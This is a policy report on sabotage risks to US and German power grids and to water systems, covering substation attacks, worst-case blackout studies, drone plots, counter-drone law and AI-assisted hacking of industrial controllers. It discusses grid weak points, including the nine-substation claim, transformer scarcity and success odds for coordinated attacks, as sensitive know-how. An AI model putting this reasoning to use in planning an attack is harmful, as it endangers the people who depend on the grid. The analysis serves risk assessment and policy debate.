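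Saurugg would put more effort into preparing the public for outages. He says complete security is impossible, and that attackers may wonder whether an attack is worth the trouble if people can cope with the result, which would reduce the number of attempts. This seems more likely to deter someone who wants to bring down a government than someone who wants attention for a cause, since the letters of September 2026 made news throughout Germany although nobody had lost power.

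### Who should pay for protection

Germany cannot guard every power line and substation, and the authorities have much else to watch. According to media reports cited by DW, the Federal Criminal Police Office counted 160 potential acts of sabotage against critical infrastructure in 2026 up to early September, along with more than 700 suspicious drone sightings, in an internal document. As with the American totals, some of the 160 incidents may not have been sabotage, and the figure covers railways and defence companies as well as energy.

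Ingbert Liebing, head of the municipal utilities' association VKU, argued after the September attacks that preventing sabotage is a job for the police and the intelligence services. He said the utilities were already doing all they could and the state "must not shift its responsibility for public security onto businesses". *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* (Wehrmann, 2026) reports that he wants federal and state governments to work with operators on adequately funded protection plans.

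Reul, by contrast, says companies need to invest more in protecting their own facilities. Heiko Teggatz, who chairs a police union, agrees that the duty falls first on the operators, who he thinks have the technical means but are unwilling to spend the money. Each man represents a side that would have to do more if the other did not. Liebing speaks for the utilities, Teggatz for police officers, and Reul for a state that runs a police force.

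Reul accepts that authorities such as the police are responsible for the area around a facility. No utility can run informants or search a suspect's flat, and the police cannot install a second cable or stock spare parts. The remaining dispute is mostly over who pays for fences, cameras, guards and extra capacity. A company left to itself will probably buy too little of these, because it bears only part of the loss when the power fails, and families without heating and shops without customers bear the rest. That is a reason for the state to require protection, which the public pays for through electricity bills, or to subsidise it, which the public pays for through taxes.

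Germany's new law on critical facilities, known as KRITIS, implements a 2022 EU directive on the resilience of critical services. Under the directive, operators that a government designates as critical must assess natural and man-made risks to their service, take proportionate measures to prevent incidents and recover from them, and report serious incidents, normally within 24 hours. The German law generally applies to facilities that supply at least 500,000 people.

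DW reported that the government passed the law in spring 2026 but that it had not yet taken effect in early September. Most of the directive's duties apply only ten months after an operator is designated, so the law could hardly have improved security at German sites by then. The law also leaves the argument about money unsettled, because people can still dispute how much a duty to take "proportionate" measures requires.

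### Whether to publish infrastructure data

After the first attack on 1 September, the German energy industry association BDEW asked for changes to transparency and data protection laws so that technical information about power plants and other infrastructure would no longer have to be public. It also wants operators to be able to film public spaces near critical sites. Reul acknowledged that Germans are sensitive about video surveillance and data protection. Similar calls to put security before transparency had followed the January arson attack in Berlin.

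The case for withholding data is that an attacker who has to gather information in person takes longer and runs a greater risk of being noticed. Chatbots may strengthen this case. They quickly assembled existing information for the American auditors, so facts may no longer be protected by being scattered and tedious to collect, whereas a chatbot that searches the web cannot retrieve a document that was never put online.

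Withholding data also has drawbacks. Builders need to know what is underground before they dig, researchers need data to study whether the grid can meet new demands, and residents need it to object to a planned power line. Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from people who might press a company to fix them. It works poorly for information that is already public, because copies survive in archives and possibly in AI training data. Much of a power grid also stands in open country, where anyone can see it.

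Both sides could accept a compromise in which a government publishes what the public needs to judge a project and gives finer technical data only to builders and researchers who identify themselves. That would do nothing against insiders, and it would slow some legitimate work. How much it would reduce sabotage is unknown, because investigators have not said publicly what information the Berlin attackers or the September suspect used, or whether any of it came from published data.

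## What studies say about the worst a grid attack could do

Saboteurs in the United States and Germany have so far caused outages of about four days in one county or one part of a city. Much of the worry about AI concerns a blackout that covers a region or a whole country and lasts for weeks. No small group is known to have caused one, so estimates of how bad one could be come from expert panels, computer models and comparisons with storms and accidents.

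### The National Academies study

A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, concluded that a small number of well-informed attackers could severely damage the system that carries electricity from power stations to customers. Its findings appeared in the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) after a classification review delayed publication. Transmission lines run for hundreds of miles, and many important facilities are unguarded. Utilities also built most of the grid to serve their own customers, but it now carries power between regions for competitive markets.

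An attack could black out large regions for weeks or months and cost many billions of dollars, according to *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012), the National Academies' press release for the study. The panel thought the damage could far exceed that of a natural disaster such as Hurricane Sandy.

These conclusions describe what is possible and give little idea of how likely it is. The phrase "well-informed" matters most for AI, since a chatbot can supply information. But the panel's attackers need not be low-resource in any other respect. A few former grid engineers with money and discipline would also fit the description.

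A blackout of several weeks would also do harm that customer-hours don't measure. A 2010 report by the Energy Department and NERC predicted that supplies of food, water and fuel would degrade within days and that widespread social unrest would follow, according to a magazine article by Christopher Cox quoted in Fitzgerald's *What if America Went Completely Dark?* (2026). Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, is sceptical of such scenarios. He calls a cyberattack on that scale extremely difficult and uses hurricanes as evidence of what a long blackout would be like.

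Hurricanes are better evidence about a regional disaster than about a national one. Fortune (2026) reports that Hurricane Ida knocked out all eight transmission lines into New Orleans in August 2021, and that recovery took weeks in places. A city in that position can get repair crews, fuel and food from regions that still have power, but in a national blackout there would be far less help to send.

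### The nine-substation claim

In 2013, while Jon Wellinghoff chaired FERC, the commission modelled the simultaneous loss of several important substations. It found that an attack on as few as nine of the country's 45,000 transmission substations at once could cause a nationwide blackout, according to Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014). Someone leaked the analysis to the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported this finding in March 2014. Wellinghoff repeated the claim in the *New York Times Magazine* in August 2026, in a passage that NextDraft's *Darkness Visible* reproduces.

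The United States has three main grids, in the east, the west and Texas. The links between them are limited, so a failure that spreads through one does not normally reach the others. For a national blackout, all three would have to fail at the same time.

According to E&E News' *FERC moving to protect ‘sensitive’ information on the grid*, FERC staff described the analysis as hypothetical, and the Department of Energy called the loss of all the critical substations a "highly unlikely assumption". The department also said that even such a loss would leave "islands of power" and would not black out the whole country.

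An island is a part of the grid that has separated from the rest and runs on its own. If its power stations can meet its demand, customers keep their power. If they cannot, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to restore the balance, and if that also fails, the whole island loses power. Rehtanz made a similar point about the European grid, which has split several times with only minor interruptions. But none of those splits was caused by nine simultaneous attacks, and a country split into islands could still have tens of millions of people without power. The department's second objection is therefore a stronger argument against a total blackout than against a very large one.

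The first objection is stronger, at least when the attackers have few resources. The model assumes that the nine substations are already out of service, so it covers the consequences of a successful attack but not how anyone would disable all nine at once, which is most of the difficulty.

Wellinghoff's claim also leaves open how long the power would stay off. Spain and Portugal lost power for up to 16 hours on 28 April 2025, as Energy Central reports. Nobody had attacked the grid. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* summarises the final report, in which ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, blamed failures in voltage control, protection settings and the monitoring of small generators. A blackout can evidently spread across a whole country quickly. Most customers had power again by the next morning because the equipment was largely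 intact and operators could restart the grid. To keep the power off for weeks, attackers would also have to do lasting damage or keep interfering while operators tried to restart the grid.

Much of the public argument in 2014 was about secrecy. Cheryl LaFleur, then FERC's acting chair, told a Senate committee that publishing sensitive material on the grid "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility". Wellinghoff told investigators he had wanted to share the results with public and private experts who could help reduce the risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Road map for terrorists’ was shared with the public, never classified*. Some people who saw the presentation had never signed a confidentiality agreement.

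The Energy Department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, at first said the analysis should have been classified. By the time his office completed its *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), officials who had learned more about the analysis had settled on "sensitive but unclassified". They may have found it less alarming on a closer look, but the review covered how FERC had handled the document and did not test the model. Outside engineers still cannot check the figure of nine. LaFleur and Wellinghoff did agree that a few facilities matter far more than the rest, and the security standard that followed Metcalf relies on the same idea.

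### Why vulnerability models disagree

Researchers have published many studies of which parts of a grid matter most. Some use abstract network models, which reduce the grid to points and connections. Others use physical models, which calculate how power flows through the equipment. The two kinds often give different estimates of how serious it would be to lose a given part.

One reason is that a map of connections leaves out how heavily each line is loaded. A city may be able to lose one of its lines safely when demand is low but not when it is high, and the two cases look the same on the map. Physical models capture the difference, but they depend on assumptions about demand, protective equipment settings and what operators do in the first minutes. Protection settings were among the causes of the Iberian blackout, and a model with the wrong settings might have missed it.

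Threat assessments for cyberattacks have the same problem. In *Securing the Grid*, Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar found that academics, grid operators and policymakers disagree about which threats are most pressing, largely because they model threats inconsistently. *Securing the Grid* calls for researchers to agree on more rigorous, standard methods.

A published ranking of vulnerable components is therefore weak evidence about real outages. This also limits what an attacker gains from a chatbot that finds and summarises such rankings, since it would confidently repeat their errors and a novice could not spot them. That is little reassurance to a small town, though, because an attacker content with any outage doesn't need to know which would be worst. Whoever attacked Moore County blacked out nearly the whole county.

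### GovAI's $100 billion scenario

In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates what a cyberattack would have to achieve to cause $100 billion in economic damage. He concludes that it would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record.

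Van der Merwe considered two ways attackers could cause the worst case. They could physically damage critical equipment by interfering with the computers that control it, or they could set off a cascading blackout and then keep the power off. He found no single technical step hard enough to stop an attacker on its own. He thought operational capacity limits attackers most, because they would have to combine several different skills and coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

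This matters for AI policy because many developers have safety policies with capability thresholds, which require them to strengthen safeguards once a model can help with a specified harm. A good threshold warns of a danger that nothing else would have revealed in time. Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed at that scenario alone, and he gives separate reasons for two groups of attackers.

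Less skilled attackers would need AI to supply nearly all the capacity they lack. A model that could do so would probably also create more serious risks in other fields, so a developer that waited for the grid threshold would be reacting late, to a model that was already dangerous for other reasons. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. Fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside open conflict, and easier hacking does little to change that. AI's effect on the risk from those states is therefore unclear.

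Van der Merwe thinks a $10 billion grid cyberattack would be qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one and may make a more useful threshold. John Halstead, also of GovAI, told Transformer in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, may have been the costliest cyberattack in history, with $10 billion in damage. NotPetya was not a grid attack, but if Halstead is right, a $10 billion threshold is close to the worst damage any cyberattack has done so far, and $100 billion is ten times that.

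The estimate of $100 billion for 100 million people without power for a week works out to about $1,000 per person, or $6 per person per hour. The figures below apply that rate to other blackouts to give a rough sense of scale. They are upper limits because they assume that everyone affected lost power for the whole period. They count two people for each customer in Moore County and the whole population of Spain and Portugal.

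| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Person-hours without power | Cost at about $6 per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore County, 2022 | 90,000 | 4 days | 8.6 million | $50 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 60 million | 16 hours | 960 million | $6 billion |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 1 week | 16.8 billion | $100 billion |

Real costs don't rise evenly over the course of a blackout. The first hour may spoil a factory's output while the second adds little. After some days, hospitals run out of fuel and every further hour costs more. Even so, it would take about 200 outages like the one in Moore County to reach $10 billion.

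### How far the argument applies to physical attacks

Van der Merwe's report is about hacking, while the attacks on American and German substations were physical. Physical attacks have already come closer to his scenario than cyberattacks have. The Moore County outage was about 1/2,000 the size of the $100 billion blackout, and the outage from the worst grid cyberattack was about 1/10,000 the size.

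Ukraine's experience supports van der Merwe's view that capacity is the main limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* describes several Russian cyberattacks that caused only limited and sometimes brief interruptions. Physical attacks did far more harm, bringing the grid to the brink of collapse in late 2022 and making rolling blackouts common. But they required repeated strikes by a national army, and the blackouts still became less severe in early 2023.

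That limit is probably tighter for physical attackers. Hackers can run copies of one program against many targets from a single location, while people who attack equipment in person have to travel to each site, and a larger team increases the risk that ended the Baltimore plot. AI agents could in principle take over much of the coordination in a cyberattack, because all of it happens on computers. In a physical attack, they could draw up the schedule, but people would still have to carry it out.

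Wellinghoff's claim is the main reason to doubt this conclusion. If attacking nine substations were enough, a group would need far fewer people than it would to attack hundreds. Nine is still a lot for amateurs. To use invented figures, if each attack independently had an 80% chance of success, all nine would succeed about 13% of the time. At 50% each, the chance would fall to about 1 in 500.

By the same arithmetic, AI could matter more for a large plot than for a small one. If better planning raised the chance of success at each site from 80% to 90%, a lone attack would be only an eighth more likely to succeed, but the chance of all nine succeeding would nearly triple, to 39%. Small improvements compound when a plan needs every part to work, so a test that finds only a modest benefit from AI planning help could understate its value to an organised group. The group would still have to find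 nine teams and keep the plot secret.

Other parts of the argument apply less well. An AI that let novices hack hundreds of grid targets would have general hacking ability, so van der Merwe expects it to prove dangerous elsewhere first. Planning a physical attack on one substation is a narrower task. A model might help with it without posing an exceptional risk in any other field, so developers can't count on the model crossing a different risk threshold first. Fear of military retaliation restrains states but means little to an extremist with no country to defend, though the risk of prison may deter some.

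A $10 billion threshold would exclude most of the physical risk from low-resource attackers. Nothing they are known to have done to a grid comes near it. Twenty attacks on the scale of Moore County in one year would be a national emergency but would reach only a tenth of it. For this kind of attacker, the number of local outages each year is a better measure than the size of the worst imaginable one. The extreme case still deserves some weight because the harm would be so great. Braun judges that a lasting national blackout in Germany is possible but would need several failures to coincide, which seems about right for the United States as well.

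### Spare transformers and recovery

The harm from a large blackout depends largely on how long repairs take. In van der Merwe's scenario, restoring power after two days instead of seven would cut the cost from $100 billion to about $29 billion, assuming the same hourly rate.

Large high-voltage transformers are usually the slowest items to replace. The Congressional Research Service (2016) noted that manufacturers can take over a year to make one. Power Magazine reported that the National Academies panel said delivery could take from months to years and that most were no longer made in the United States. Manufacturers often build each one for a particular place in the grid, so a unit from elsewhere may not fit.

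Large transformers are hard to move. Each weighs 200 to 400 tons and is about the size of a small house, according to the online essay *Solar Storms*. It travels on special rail cars after months of planning and permits, and the trip can take weeks. Engineers have to consider the bridges and tunnels on the route before they design the transformer.

These times apply to a new unit, but utilities can often restore service sooner by repairing some damaged equipment, rerouting power around the rest and using spares. PG&E had Metcalf working again in 27 days, and Duke Energy restored power in Moore County in four. The wait for new units determines how long recovery takes when an attack or a storm destroys more equipment than the available spares can replace.

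Keeping a spare for every large transformer would be expensive, and many might never be used, so American utilities have set up voluntary programmes to share spares. If ten companies each have a 5% chance of needing a spare in a given year, their needs are independent, and they restock every year, two shared spares will be enough in about 99 years out of 100. Without sharing, each company would have to buy its own. The companies would need to agree on compatible designs and on who gets a spare first in an emergency.

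Sharing spares works because accidents rarely hit several members at once. In a coordinated attack or a severe solar storm, several members could need the same spares in the same week, and the emptied pool would take more than a year to refill. Sharing schemes therefore protect very well against the attacks that low-resource groups have carried out, but much less well against the one Wellinghoff describes.

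The National Academies panel proposed a stockpile of universal recovery transformers, which would be smaller and easier to move than ordinary ones and would work in many places. They would waste more energy, so utilities would use them only until the permanent replacements arrived. The panel thought the stockpile could drastically shorten the time it takes to restore disabled systems.

Transformers were still in short supply in 2026. Fitzgerald lists the shortage among the concerns in Cox's article, along with ageing equipment and rapidly growing demand for electricity from data centres. Utilities need transformers to connect new customers as well as to hold in reserve, so growth in demand can leave fewer for emergencies. By adding to this demand, AI may make attacks more harmful even if it gives the attacker no help.

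Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so after a complete blackout operators begin with a few units that can start alone and use them to bring back the others, a procedure known as a black start. Many utilities rely on fossil fuels for this, and Cox warns that the chance of recovery would fall as supplies ran out. Keeping fuel in reserve and practicing black starts regularly costs much less than buying a second set of transformers.

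Faster recovery reduces the harm from each disruption whether or not the attacker used AI, so it can offset a rise in attempts. If AI doubled the number of attempts and utilities halved the average outage time, the expected harm would stay the same.

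## Drone plots against the grid and what autonomy changes

People who attack a substation in person have to travel to it, which limits how many sites a small group can reach. A drone keeps the attacker at a distance, and an autonomous drone, which can carry out part or all of a flight without a human pilot, might let one person do the work of several. Two American cases are well documented, one in Pennsylvania in 2020 and one in Nashville in 2024. Neither cut anyone's power, and neither is publicly known to have involved autonomy.

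### Pennsylvania, 2020

In July 2020 a drone crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania without harming the equipment or the electricity supply. More than a year later, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center told other agencies in a memo that someone had probably meant the drone to damage or disrupt the substation. They called this the first known case in the United States of a modified drone likely used against energy infrastructure, according to CNN's *Drone at Pennsylvania electric substation was first to 'specifically target energy infrastructure'* (2021).

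The operator is unknown and could have been a skilled hobbyist, a former utility worker or somebody with more backing. The agencies therefore had to judge intent without a suspect or a stated motive. The memo drew on a review of drone incidents since 2017, which amounts to one likely attempt in more than four years. That may be an undercount, since investigators can examine a drone that crashes but may never hear of one that turns back.

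### Nashville, 2024

Far more is known about Skyler Philippi, a white supremacist from Columbia, Tennessee. According to the Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*, he told one informant in June 2024 that he wanted to commit a mass shooting. In July he told another that attacking several substations would "shock the system" and make others fail. He had read about earlier attacks on substations and settled on a drone carrying explosives. In August he told an undercover FBI employee about his past ties to the Atomwaffen Division, the neo-Nazi group founded by Brandon Russell of the Baltimore plot.

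Undercover employees gave Philippi what he believed were explosives, and on 2 November 2024 they drove with him to the launch site, as ABC News' *Man arrested after federal officials say he sought to destroy Nashville power* reports. They acted as his lookouts, and agents arrested him beside the drone, which he had already switched on. The supposed explosives were inert, according to the Nashville Scene, a local newspaper.

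On 9 September 2025 he pleaded guilty to attempting to destroy an energy facility and attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, a term that in federal law covers ordinary bombs. He faced up to life in prison, and the court set sentencing for 8 January 2026.

How close he came to a successful attack depends on what he would have done without the FBI. The devices were inert, so the substation was in no danger from them, and nobody knows whether he could have obtained working ones. He clearly intended to carry out the attack, and utility associations cite the case as proof that the danger is "far from hypothetical". He was talking about substations before the undercover employees entered the case, but not before the informants did. An FBI official said the attack could have cut power to thousands of homes, which would have made it smaller than the Moore County outage.

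The Nashville Scene reports that Philippi had built and tested the drone himself, so flying was apparently not what held him back. He sought the explosives from other people, who worked for the FBI.

In an August letter asking for stronger federal rules, the American Public Power Association (2026) and three other utility associations cited only the Pennsylvania and Nashville cases as drone attempts on American electricity sites, though a more serious case would have strengthened their request. However, GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, notes that the full scope of such incidents is not publicly known.

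### What a drone changes, and what autonomy adds

Any drone, whether piloted or autonomous, lets the attacker stay away from the site. Fences and guards are less of an obstacle, and the attacker is less likely to be caught on the spot. In the risk formula, this could raise the chance of carrying out an attack, and also the number of attempts if some people would attack from a distance but not in person. The first effect may be small, because the people who attacked Metcalf and Moore County went to the sites themselves and still got away.

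A drone also creates new ways to fail. The one in Pennsylvania crashed, and Philippi went looking for suppliers because of the method he chose. Using a drone probably made his preparations more likely to be noticed, and detection is what ended his plot.

Autonomy does two further things. It reduces the need for a skilled pilot, and it lets one person manage more aircraft.

Replacing the pilot can raise the risk only up to a limit, for the same reason that planning help can. If a would-be attacker could already fly well enough 9 times in 10, perfect autonomy would multiply the risk by at most 1/0.9, an increase of about 11%. If they could do so only 1 time in 4, it might multiply the risk by four. Drones on sale already do part of the flying, so today's success rate is probably closer to 9 in 10 than to 1 in 4, and Philippi's test flights are consistent with that. Autonomy could also add attempts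 by people who would never have learned to fly, and the increase in risk from those attempts has no such limit.

More aircraft per person could raise both the chance that an attempt disrupts service and the harm when it does. Suppose one aircraft has a 30% chance of causing an outage. With five independent aircraft, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 83%. The real figure would be lower, because aircraft running the same software can all fail in the same way.

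Each extra aircraft also needs equipment and preparation, which software doesn't provide. In this invented example, if preparing one aircraft goes unnoticed 8 times in 10, a lone aircraft succeeds 24% of the time overall. If preparing five goes unnoticed only 3 times in 10, the five succeed about 25% of the time, so the added risk of detection cancels nearly all the advantage of using more aircraft.

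Autonomy matters most for a plot against several substations, like the nine in Wellinghoff's claim. A group with autonomous aircraft might need fewer people on the day, which would lower the risk that a conspirator talks. It would still have to obtain the materials for every site and get an aircraft within range of each one. Spare capacity and repair crews would limit the damage as they do after any other attack on the grid.

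None of this depends on chatbots, which mainly affect planning, although the congressional auditors' test of four chatbots included a drone scenario. A person could use a chatbot to plan an attack that involves no drone, or buy an autonomous drone without ever consulting a chatbot.

### How far Ukraine is a guide

Russia's campaign against Ukraine has shown that drones and missiles can wreck a power system. European officials worry that drone attacks could cut off power to millions of people, as Russian strikes have often done in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

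Protect Our Power (2023), an American advocacy group, considered whether the same could happen in the United States. It accepted that Russia launches large drones from its own territory, where it can also maintain them, and that America's potential enemies have no such base nearby. But it argued that they could instead launch smaller drones from inside the country, much as the September 11 hijackers used flights from American airports.

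That answers the objection about distance but not the one about resources. The hijackers were nineteen men funded by al-Qaeda, and several had trained as pilots. Russia has factories, trained crews and military intelligence. If 1 drone in 20 reaches its target, an army that launches 100 can expect five hits, while a person with one drone has a 5% chance. The army can also study the results and try again the next night. A lone attacker may get a second attempt, as the German suspect allegedly did, but the police will already be looking for him.

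The war in Ukraine is good evidence of what drones can do to a grid, but not of what an untrained civilian could do with one. Some of what the war has produced will still reach civilians. Cheaper parts and experienced operators can spread beyond the battlefield, but software spreads most easily because copying it costs almost nothing. Autonomy software is therefore more likely than explosives or military intelligence to pass from armies to amateurs.

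The industry's own exercises have the same limitation. In November 2025, hundreds of organisations took part in GridEx VIII, a security exercise run by the grid reliability body NERC. Utility Dive reports that several drones attacked electricity sites in one scenario, but the imagined enemy was a foreign state.

### How quickly attackers are taking up drones

GNET's researchers place Philippi's plot "squarely within broader trends" in non-state groups' use of new technology, and call it one of the first known extremist plots to use drones against American infrastructure. On this view, the Pennsylvania and Nashville cases are early examples of plots that will become more common as drones get cheaper and easier to fly. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, an airspace security firm that sells protection against drones, also told Utility Dive that the threat to utilities is growing.

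The record so far fits slower adoption better. The National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* counts almost 800,000 registered drones in the United States, plus an unknown number of unregistered ones, but it also names only Pennsylvania and Tennessee as places where someone tried to damage power stations with a drone. Melissa Swisher of SkySafe, which tracks drones, says most incidents near critical infrastructure appear to involve surveillance or reconnaissance rather than direct attack. Extremists may also see little reason to change methods, since whoever blacked out Moore County is not known to have used a drone.

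However, two known attempts in about six years, or one every three years, are too few to rule out a recent increase. If the true rate doubled, there would still be about a 1 in 7 chance of no attempts in the next three years. Either a quiet period or a second plot like the one in Nashville would therefore be only weak evidence about whether attempts had become more common.

The disagreement is partly about what has been holding people back. Autonomy should bring a marked rise in attempts if the obstacle was the difficulty of flying, but it will change much less if the obstacle was getting explosives or a lack of people who want to black out a city. Philippi's case favours explosives or motive as the explanation, but he could fly, so his case doesn't show whether others gave up because they couldn't.

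### Who may stop a drone in the United States

American regulators treat a drone like any other aircraft, so a utility that brings one down over its own substation risks federal penalties. In 2022 only four federal agencies could legally intercept drones, according to an industry report quoted by PNNL, a national laboratory. Local police had no clear authority to stop a drone heading for a substation.

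The SAFER SKIES Act, signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies that authority for credible threats to places such as critical infrastructure and large public venues. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security issued the detailed rules on 1 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two levels of certification. The lower level allows officers to detect and track drones, warn their operators and confiscate the aircraft. To disable, take over or destroy a drone, officers need the higher level, which they get from an FBI training centre. They may use only technology from federally approved lists.

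| Who | Detecting and tracking | Stopping a drone in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Certain federal agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Police with the lower certification | Yes | No |
| Police with the higher certification | Yes | Yes |
| Utilities | Some do, but their legal authority is unclear | No clear authority |

Jamming raised a separate problem because federal law forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio communications. On 2 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that police working within the new scheme could share the federal government's immunity from that ban. It also gave them nationwide permission to operate approved systems for 180 days, which expires at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC extends it.

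CTIA, the wireless industry's association, asked the FCC in August to reconsider. It argues that Congress could have exempted local police from the ban but did not, and that the immunity covers only people acting as agents of the federal government. It also fears that jammers will disrupt ordinary calls, and wants a monitored pilot programme before wider use. The concern about calls is serious because people near a substation may need their phones most during an attack.

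The new powers will help most where police can expect trouble, such as at a stadium on match day. They will help less at the United States' roughly 55,000 substations, most of which have no officer nearby. In Nashville, informants stopped the attack before take-off. Police work of that kind makes it harder to prepare an attack unnoticed, and it is as useful against an autonomous drone as against a piloted one.

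### What utilities say is missing

Utilities mainly want the authority to act against drones themselves. Kimberly Mielcarek of NERC told Utility Dive that utilities monitor normal drone traffic near important sites but can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, which is often too late. GridEx participants also complained that government agencies give varying guidance on which detection technology is legal, and NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to clarify this.

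Senator Tom Cotton's office announced a Senate bill on drone defense in April, in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Protect Critical Infrastructure from Drones* (2026), and a House version followed in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) states in its findings that private owners lack clear authority to detect, track and stop drones independently. The bill would give some private operators limited powers under federal oversight, CBS News reports. The law firm Woods Rogers, in *Senate Bill and FAA May Expand Airspace Protection and Counter Drone Options*, says these operators would have to complete federal training and use approved technology. The firm supports the idea, arguing that even local police may arrive too late.

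The case against bringing down a drone at every alarm is that most drones near a substation are harmless. If 1 in 10,000 were hostile, and a detection system flagged 99% of hostile drones and 1% of harmless ones, about 100 of every 101 alarms would be false. A guard who responded this way would mostly hit drones flown by hobbyists, surveyors and perhaps the utility's own inspectors, and each one could injure somebody when it fell.

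Flight restrictions would reduce that problem. In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed letting sites in sixteen sectors, including energy production and water treatment, apply for limits on drone flights around them, according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* (2026). The proposal carries out a 2016 law. Most hobbyists would obey the limits, though a saboteur would ignore them. If harmless flights fell by nine-tenths in the example above, a guard would have far fewer alarms to check, although 10 in 11 would still be false.

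The utility associations support the proposal but say it leaves out nearly everything they want to protect. About 98% of American substations fall below its general voltage threshold, including some that the post-Metcalf standard treats as critical. The associations want a lower threshold and automatic eligibility for those critical sites. They are right on this point, because a substation can matter for what depends on it as well as for its voltage. But restricting flights over many thousands more sites would close a lot of airspace to people with legitimate reasons to fly there.

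The associations also object that applicants would have to describe their weaknesses and security plans to the FAA, because they fear that a central collection of this information would attract attackers. They propose that utilities certify their own need for protection and keep the evidence for auditors. This would keep the data safer but make the utilities' claims harder for outsiders to check. The German argument over publishing infrastructure data involves a sharper version of the same trade-off. Cost matters too, because utilities pass the price of detection equipment on to their customers.

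### Europe

European governments are considering whether to let utilities and other infrastructure companies bring down drones, which most American utilities are not allowed to do. Reuters described tests of jammers and interceptor drones at a former flight-test base south of Paris in October 2026. The potential customers for such equipment were once only governments, police and armies, but now include private companies.

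Rules differ across Europe, so a company with sites in several countries may have to train its staff separately for each. The pressure for change comes from drone incursions and "hybrid attacks" since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Equipment bought to defend against a hostile state might also stop an amateur, but it would be hard to justify the expense of installing it at every substation to stop low-resource attackers alone.

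## AI-assisted hacking of water systems in 2026

A hacker can attack a utility from another country. The usual target is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. In summer 2026, hackers interfered with PLCs at water utilities across the United States. In August, federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write software to attack these controllers. There is little public evidence connecting the incidents at the utilities to this use of AI.

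### The summer campaign

The first reports came from Minnesota, where several towns told residents about problems at their water plants between 26 and 28 July, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). One town declared a brief state of emergency, then decided the immediate threat had passed. The University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that hackers disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities. One of these communities has about 1,700 residents. Other parts of the country soon had similar problems, and a county outside Atlanta briefly told people to boil their water.

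The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that hackers targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. One utility can own several such systems, so fewer than 100 utilities may have been targeted. Hackers also did not necessarily disrupt every system they targeted. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, so even 100 separate utilities would be about 1 in 1,500.

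Counts of affected states also vary. The FBI said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, some of which degraded water operations. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cited unnamed sources for its count. In late August, *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month* (Alger, 2026) named six states with confirmed attacks. The numbers probably differ because only some include suspected attacks.

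The hackers locked operators out of their controllers. CISA said this had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, in which staff run pumps and valves by hand. This is slow and can occupy most of a small utility's staff, but it keeps water flowing. A boil-water notice is usually a precaution. When pressure in the pipes falls, dirty water can seep in through leaks, so the utility tells customers to boil their drinking water until tests show it is clean.

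Some places also had flooding or lost pressure, but officials found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that utilities limited the damage by quickly isolating the affected equipment. Water is also much easier to store than electricity. A full water tower can supply a town for hours after the pumps stop, which gives staff time to take over.

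In terms of the risk formula, the campaign combined many attempts with little harm per disruption. It had a precedent in late 2023, when AI models were far weaker. A group called CyberAv3ngers forced a small Pennsylvania town's water provider to switch from a remote pump to manual operation, according to Fortune's *Chinese, Iranian and Russian gangs are attacking U.S. drinking water* (2024). Hackers could evidently do this kind of damage well before 2026, though not necessarily in so many places at once.

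### What the August advisory establishes about AI

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published joint advisory AA26-231A. The NSA (2026) said in its announcement that attackers were using AI-generated scripts in "targeted reconnaissance and capability development" against one manufacturer's controllers in the United States. The sectors at risk included energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing.

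The agencies stressed that the threat was active and that attackers were also targeting other makes of controller, according to the *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) from WaterISAC, the water industry's clearinghouse for security information.

The advisory is good evidence that people who want to attack industrial equipment use AI to write code for it, but much weaker evidence of damage. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. AI's known contribution therefore falls in the planning and preparation stages of the formula.

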